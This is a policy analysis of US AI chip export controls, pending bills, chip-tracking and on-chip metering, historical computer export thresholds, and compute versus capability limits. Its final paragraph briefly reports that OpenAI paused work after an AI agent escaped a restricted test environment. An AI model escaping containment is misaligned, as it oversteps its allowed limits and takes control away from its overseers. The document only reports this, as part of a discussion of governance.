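Congress has considered several bills that would put chip controls into law. One of them, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators were likely to leave it out and include limits on American investment in Chinese technology instead. BIS adopted a similar priority for US customers a month later, but in a rule it can withdraw without a vote in Congress.

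The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that this version included a two-year ban on sales of Blackwell chips to China. The version for the Senate's defence bill shortened the ban to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a reposted news article.

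Under the April text of the Senate bill, BIS would have to refuse any licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a density of 21 or more if its TPP is at least 1,600. BIS could still license the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which were already on sale and fall below these levels. For data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at BIS's much lower 2023 limits, so a new chip designed to have a TPP of 20,999 would be illegal to sell to China. BIS's January rule has a similar cut-off, but only in its summary.

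The April text would also cancel existing licences, including any still in force from BIS's approvals for more than 879,000 chips. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications, even for the H200, until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, but an administration that wanted to resume sales would have good reason to write it quickly.

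After that, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence, with the buyer and quantity, at least 30 days before approving it. Brian Mast's version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Congress block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within that time. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. The notice may be more useful to Congress than the power to block sales, since licence applications are normally confidential.

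The Remote Access Security Act deals with rented chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the Congressional Record. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would let officials extend export controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS could then restrict a Chinese company's remote use of chips in Texas, which its November rule does not cover. But the Act would authorise these controls, not require them, so a later administration could drop them as easily as any other regulation.

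The Chip Security Act would require companies to help the government determine where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. According to Faisal, the three that Tim Scott agreed to add to the defence bill are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) says this was the first time he had signalled support for the chip measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also includes language on remote access. In November, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC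 News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Harder to reverse, harder to update

A president can change a regulation in weeks, but needs Congress to change a statute. If the AI OVERWATCH Act had been in force in 2025, BIS could not have licensed the weakened Blackwell chip that Trump said he might accept.

The same rigidity makes mistakes hard to correct. Under the April text, BIS could not change the technical definitions until 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. It would then need a majority vote of the interagency export committee, 30 days of consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security. At the growth rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the best chips become about 2.6 times as fast in 24 months, so a limit of 21,000 would fall from 35% of the best chip's TPP to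 about 13%.

This delay matters more for loosening the limits than for tightening them. If a chip designer found a gap in the statute, BIS could presumably still use its ordinary powers to require a licence by rule or letter. A definition that was too broad would be harder to fix. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses ordinary graphics memory, already exceeds 1,400 gigabytes per second, and much less powerful data-centre products may do so within a few years.

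A statute also depends on officials to enforce it. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and Congress has few quick ways to make an unwilling agency act. For chips below the threshold for an outright ban, BIS would still decide whether to grant each licence.

### Location checks and on-chip meters

Putting export limits into law does not by itself let officials detect that a server has moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would allow three ways to check where chips are: inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves.

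The signal method can use the time a message takes to travel to limit how far away a chip could be. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip, or someone who has stolen its key, is within 500 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. The method also can't distinguish between places as close together as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip remotely.

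Ansari rates how soon companies could build different hardware measures. Cloud providers can already use their billing records to see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but each sees only its own customers. Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. One set of classifiers did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such tools against users who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate simulation.

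A meter inside the chip would be much more useful for a cap on total compute, because it could count operations wherever the chip was. One proposal would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across a processor. Each block would hold an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and would disable part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that enters and leaves it.

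Ansari classifies these meters as needing research and development because no working prototype exists. H100s already have counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Chips sold in the meantime would have no such meter.

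### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This suggests that some tracking is practical, but it doesn't show that the tracking would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

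The more serious concerns are that a tracking system could slow a chip down or give attackers another way in. A version of the Chip Security proposal published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have ordered a study of both risks. The security risk depends on the design. A chip that only signs a random number gives outsiders no control over its work, but a meter that can disable the chip would be a valuable target for a hostile government or a criminal.

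Chip companies also fear losing customers. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report, says that three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable location checks would instead increase sales and speed up export approvals. The three companies develop this technology and acknowledged that they would benefit from the bill. Some buyers probably would object to American tracking, as Beijing's complaints about the H20 suggest. But an honest data-centre operator in Malaysia now needs a licence for advanced chips, and its application would be stronger if it could prove that its existing chips had never left the building.

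## Whether limits on computing power can be credible

A limit is credible if the people it affects expect it to hold and act on that expectation. For a chip limit, this would mean that Nvidia stops designing products for sales it doesn't expect to make, Chinese developers plan around the chips they can get, and data-centre operators turn away tenants they would later have to drop. Credibility is different from strictness. In November 2026 companies could still apply for licences to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia based its forecast on what it expected to happen and left those sales out.

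### The time-inconsistency problem

Governments sometimes have a good reason to make a promise and, later, an equally good reason to break it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule, even if its goals never change and it knows exactly what effects its actions will have.

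One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will be better off protecting them, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams. Kydland and Prescott argue that this happens, even though nobody is short-sighted, because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations about their decisions shaped people's earlier choices.

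They set out the problem for two periods. Let p1 and p2 be the government's policies, x1 and x2 the decisions of companies and households, and S the value of the outcome to society. By the second period x1 is already fixed, so an official chooses the p2 for which a small change would bring no further gain:

(∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂p2) + ∂S/∂p2 = 0

The best plan, seen from the start, has another term on the left-hand side:

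(∂x1/∂p2) × [∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)]

The part before the brackets is how much the expected later policy changes what people do now, and the part inside is how much those early decisions matter. If either is zero, officials lose nothing by deciding as they go. For chips, neither is close to zero. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s while many observers expected a restriction, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the restriction came.

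The US government can have reason to relax a chip limit after companies have adjusted to it. When it announces that China can't have chips above a certain level, it benefits most if everyone plans for the limit to last. Chinese developers respond by moving some of their spending to Huawei. As the restricted chip ages, the harm from selling it seems smaller, while sales would bring in revenue, give officials something to trade, and perhaps win customers back from Huawei. So officials relax the limit. This is roughly what happened with the H200, and companies will remember it when the government announces its next limit.

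Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, involves a promise instead of a threat. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage them, but once an invention exists, the efficient choice is to let everyone copy it. Nvidia's complaint about the H20 is similar, because the United States went back on its permission to sell the chip. It has also gone back on threats to withhold chips.

The theory does not explain everything that happened. Kydland and Prescott assume fixed goals, but a new president took office in January 2025. They also note that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect. The election can't explain, however, why the same administration restricted the H20 in April and agreed to release it in July. Trade talks probably can, which suggests the limit was unstable because it had value in negotiations.

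In the theory of rules and discretion, a limit can change and still count as a rule. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can specify in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. A limit that rose on a published schedule would meet that definition. BIS said in 2023 that its parameters might need re-evaluation, but it left the response to officials' discretion.

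### What companies do when they expect a change

Lobbying against a limit is worth nothing to a chip company if the limit is certain to hold, but even a small chance of changing it can make lobbying worthwhile. Nvidia estimated in 2025 that the H20 restriction would cost it about $8 billion in revenue in one quarter. If lobbying raised the chance of recovering that revenue by one percentage point, it would be worth $80 million in expected sales per quarter. Each success also raises the expected return on the next attempt. Jensen Huang had lobbied for months before the government opened the way for the H200.

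Unstable limits also encourage stockpiling. A company with a year's supply of chips can wait out a restriction it expects to be temporary without paying for a substitute, so companies have reason to buy more than they need while sales are allowed. Gupta and colleagues observed in November 2024 that Chinese companies stockpiled whenever they saw new restrictions coming, and warned that talk of restricting the H20 might prompt more stockpiling. The orders placed in early 2025 fit that warning.

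Companies have more reason to build substitutes when they expect limits to tighten, because waiting doesn't help if a restriction lasts. Suppose a developer could move its software to Huawei's chips for $100 million, and the move would save $300 million if American chips stayed unavailable but nothing if they returned. The developer should move if it thinks the chance of a lasting restriction is above one in three. Huawei had to invest in substitutes after the United States cut it off from American technology in 2019. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and five from elsewhere.

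A fully credible limit gives China the strongest reason to replace American chips. The United States would gain most if Chinese developers neglected the alternatives because they expected to receive American chips, and then didn't receive them, but this would be hard to do more than once. After four years of reversals, Chinese companies have reason to see American supply as unreliable and American limits as negotiable. That combination encourages both substitutes and lobbying, and is probably worse for the United States than a consistently strict or consistently permissive policy.

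### An earlier limit on computers

The United States has tried to limit exports of computing power before. In the 1990s and 2000s, exporters needed a licence to send a computer to China, Russia, India and other countries if its performance exceeded a threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Presidents repeatedly raised that threshold.

| Date | Level at which a computer for China needed a licence |
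|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for potential military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", under a new formula |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, counted seven revisions since 1993. Together they raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling it about every ten months.

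The threshold applied to each machine, so a buyer could get around it by linking several weaker ones. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence threshold was 28,000. One of its examples was at a research centre in India, a restricted country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos told the auditors, however, that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance computer.

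Congress had tried to slow the increases. A 1998 law required the president to justify each one by explaining which comparable computers were available abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry coalition. The administration told Congress that ten companies would soon sell servers at the new level, but GAO found only one that did. Commerce officials said they had not studied what was available abroad because the industry had made its case informally. Industry representatives had also argued, much as Nvidia does today, that China was the important long-term market and that foreign competitors would take it if the threshold was not raised.

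GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) had already reached a similar conclusion about the previous increase in the threshold. The duty to explain each change gave Congress better information but did not stop the president from raising the threshold. That is a reason for caution about the notice requirements in the AI OVERWATCH bill.

The measure of computing power also became outdated. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), operations on short numbers had inflated some processors' scores. The replacement formula counted only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. Today it would miss most of the performance that matters for AI, since the H800 kept very little 64-bit capacity and was still excellent at training language models.

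The comparison with AI chips holds in several respects. Both sets of limits applied to individual products, so buyers could combine weaker products. Both used measures of performance that suited some jobs better than others, and both left officials dependent on companies for information about the market.

The comparison with earlier controls on high-performance computers fails most clearly on supply. The administration's list in 2001 included companies from France, Germany and Japan as well as the United States. GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* shows that the government was still adjusting the controls in 2006, and it considered the "widespread foreign availability" of computing power when it set that year's threshold. By contrast, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. BIS has also kept the 4,800 TPP limit since 2022. It allowed exports of more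 powerful chips by changing how it reviews licences, which is easier to undo than raising the limit for everyone.

The present limits are harder to hold, however, because more money is at stake. Commerce Department figures in 2002 suggested that countries of concern bought few computers near the new threshold, whereas Nvidia expects China's market for AI accelerators to reach nearly $50 billion.

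### Does better software overtake the limits?

Pessimists about compute governance argue that companies design chips to get around the limits, governments trade the limits away, and better algorithms make them irrelevant. The A800 and H800 support the first claim, although Nvidia had to give up most of the H100's arithmetic speed to make the H20. The second claim has the strongest support, since officials exchanged access to chips for magnets and a share of revenue. The third is the hardest to test.

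Sara Hooker argued in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. The relationship changes because developers need less computing power over time to reach the same capability, a trend Epoch AI describes as rising "software efficiency".

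In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, halving every 13 months. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a 370,000th of the compute in DeepSeek-V3's main run, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

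As with the software that Tencent and DeepSeek used, falling compute needs help a country reach a fixed capability more than they help it catch up with a country that has more chips. The country with more chips may even gain more from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grew smoothly between those points, the efficiency multiplier would be about 24% higher for a developer with seven times as much compute as a rival, which would add modestly to that developer's lead.

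More recent evidence on frontier models comes from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation group METR, calculated that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

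This does not establish that compute needs fell seven times as fast. METR plotted loss against each model's date, so the curve includes gains from larger training runs as well as better methods. The pseudonymous writer gw offers an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power within a few months. If so, much of the acceleration came from compute, which would support the case for controlling it.

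The greater threat to compute limits is that AI may speed up the research that reduces compute needs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already about doubled the pace of research, and that a shortage of compute for experiments didn't prevent this. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage will hold research back, but that it could still do so later. A cap on chips would slow frontier AI much less if researchers could keep improving methods on the chips they already had.

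### What supports the optimistic case

Optimists argue that the limits raise costs even if some chips get past them, that the controls have widened since 2022, and that the supply of chips remains concentrated. There is good evidence for the first claim, since DeepSeek had to work around slower links between chips.

CSIS accepts that the controls briefly set China back, but calls them at best a short-term palliative. It points to laboratory advances such as a transistor from Peking University that could run 40% faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices on 10% less energy. But one fast transistor doesn't show that China can manufacture accelerators by the million, and Huawei's output in 2026 still depended heavily on foreign memory. CSIS's distinction between chips and the machines that make them is more useful. Smugglers can hide a small chip, but chipmaking equipment is heavy, rare and difficult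 to install without the supplier's help. Controls on equipment are therefore easier to enforce, and they also help keep chip supply concentrated.

The controls now cover more of the ways to obtain computing power, including memory, foundries and rented chips, but officials also have more discretion to permit sales. Exporters and buyers can reasonably expect some form of control to last, but they have much less reason to expect any particular threshold to last.

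The newest limit may already be changing behaviour. The data-centre operators and banks that reportedly pulled back before the February 2027 deadline seem to have found the limit credible, though Nvidia's legal troubles may have deterred them as much as the rule did.

### Limiting frontier AI everywhere

The export controls did not restrain American developers, so they are only indirect evidence about a limit that would restrain them. A domestic limit would be easier to enforce in some ways. A US regulator could inspect a data centre in Texas, demand its purchase records and question its staff without relying on police in Singapore.

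A domestic limit on computing power would be harder to maintain than an export limit. The H20 restriction mainly cost Nvidia and AMD money, and the government still dropped it after three months. A domestic limit would also cost OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their investors money. Officials could not defend it as a way to stay ahead of China, and opponents would say it helps China. For that reason, proposals for a general limit usually involve a treaty.

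Ansari describes the researcher Haydn Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an international AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries would regulate AI according to the compute it used, and the United States would lead a partnership of allies to build frontier AI. Belfield sees the 2022 and 2023 export controls as the beginnings of an informal non-proliferation regime for chips. The controls only partly resemble such a regime, because China never agreed to them and got nothing in return for complying.

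A treaty based on chip counts would first need an agreed starting count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, so outsiders could not tell whether China was above or below a cap of three million. The parties would also have to count computing power instead of chips, because replacing an H100 with a B300 leaves the number of chips unchanged but nearly quadruples the TPP. And if the computing power needed for a given capability kept halving every 13 months, as in Patel and Han's small experiments, the cap would have to fall equally fast to hold capability steady, and few governments would agree to scrap half their usable computing power that often.

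Verification would have to be reciprocal. China would be unlikely to accept inspectors in Inner Mongolia unless its own could visit Texas, and American companies would worry about exposing their models and customers. There is also little existing practice to build on. Ansari notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to check them.

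Power use could help inspectors find very large sites. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of only 150 kilowatts, which would be easy to overlook. Twenty thousand H100s draw over 160 times as much. To learn what a known site was doing, inspectors would need meters on the chips or proof of what the owner had trained. Ansari finds that these tools are among the least developed, but argues that they don't have to be impossible to defeat. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

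Partners also have to believe that the United States will keep its commitments. Previous changes to the computer threshold had gone through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls, but in 2002 the United States raised the threshold on its own. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone could make it harder to reach agreement on other export controls.

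The recent bargains are likely to cause more resentment. The United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment for security reasons, at a real cost to their companies. It then let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese sales over a security risk that Washington accepted in exchange for money. This argument rests on incentives, and the clearest evidence for it is still the State Department's 2002 warning.

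Bargaining over chips can sometimes help a treaty. The United States could give China a reason to accept inspections by offering access to chips in return. But it has already traded access to some restricted chips for money and magnets, and Beijing's own import limits suggest that it values access less than American officials may assume.

### Limiting capability instead

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, whatever hardware it uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman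 did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

One proposal is to use perplexity as the shared measure. A better training method lowers perplexity even if the number of chips stays the same, and for that reason a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it a much better basis than compute.

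A limit on perplexity, however, would miss much of developers' recent progress, because perplexity describes a model after pretraining and much of that progress now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its products became far more capable.

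Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss is easy to game. A company could hold its pretraining loss steady and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It could also use the waiting time to develop better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose. Nvidia did something similar with the H20, keeping its memory bandwidth high because BIS had limited only arithmetic performance.

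Perplexity may be even easier to game than TPP. A company could stay under a capability limit by stopping pretraining early and teaching the model the rest later, or by choosing test data that the model predicts poorly. By contrast, Nvidia had to disable circuits permanently to lower a chip's TPP. Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Mowshowitz notes, because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. An outside body could set a common test, but it would need access to unreleased models, whereas inspectors can count chips without seeing any model. A limit on compute would therefore still be useful as a check on how large a training run a company could hide.

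For now, companies are limiting themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps delay the companies' work, so they are more credible than statements alone. But each company can end its own pause at any time, and has more reason to do so as its competitors catch up.
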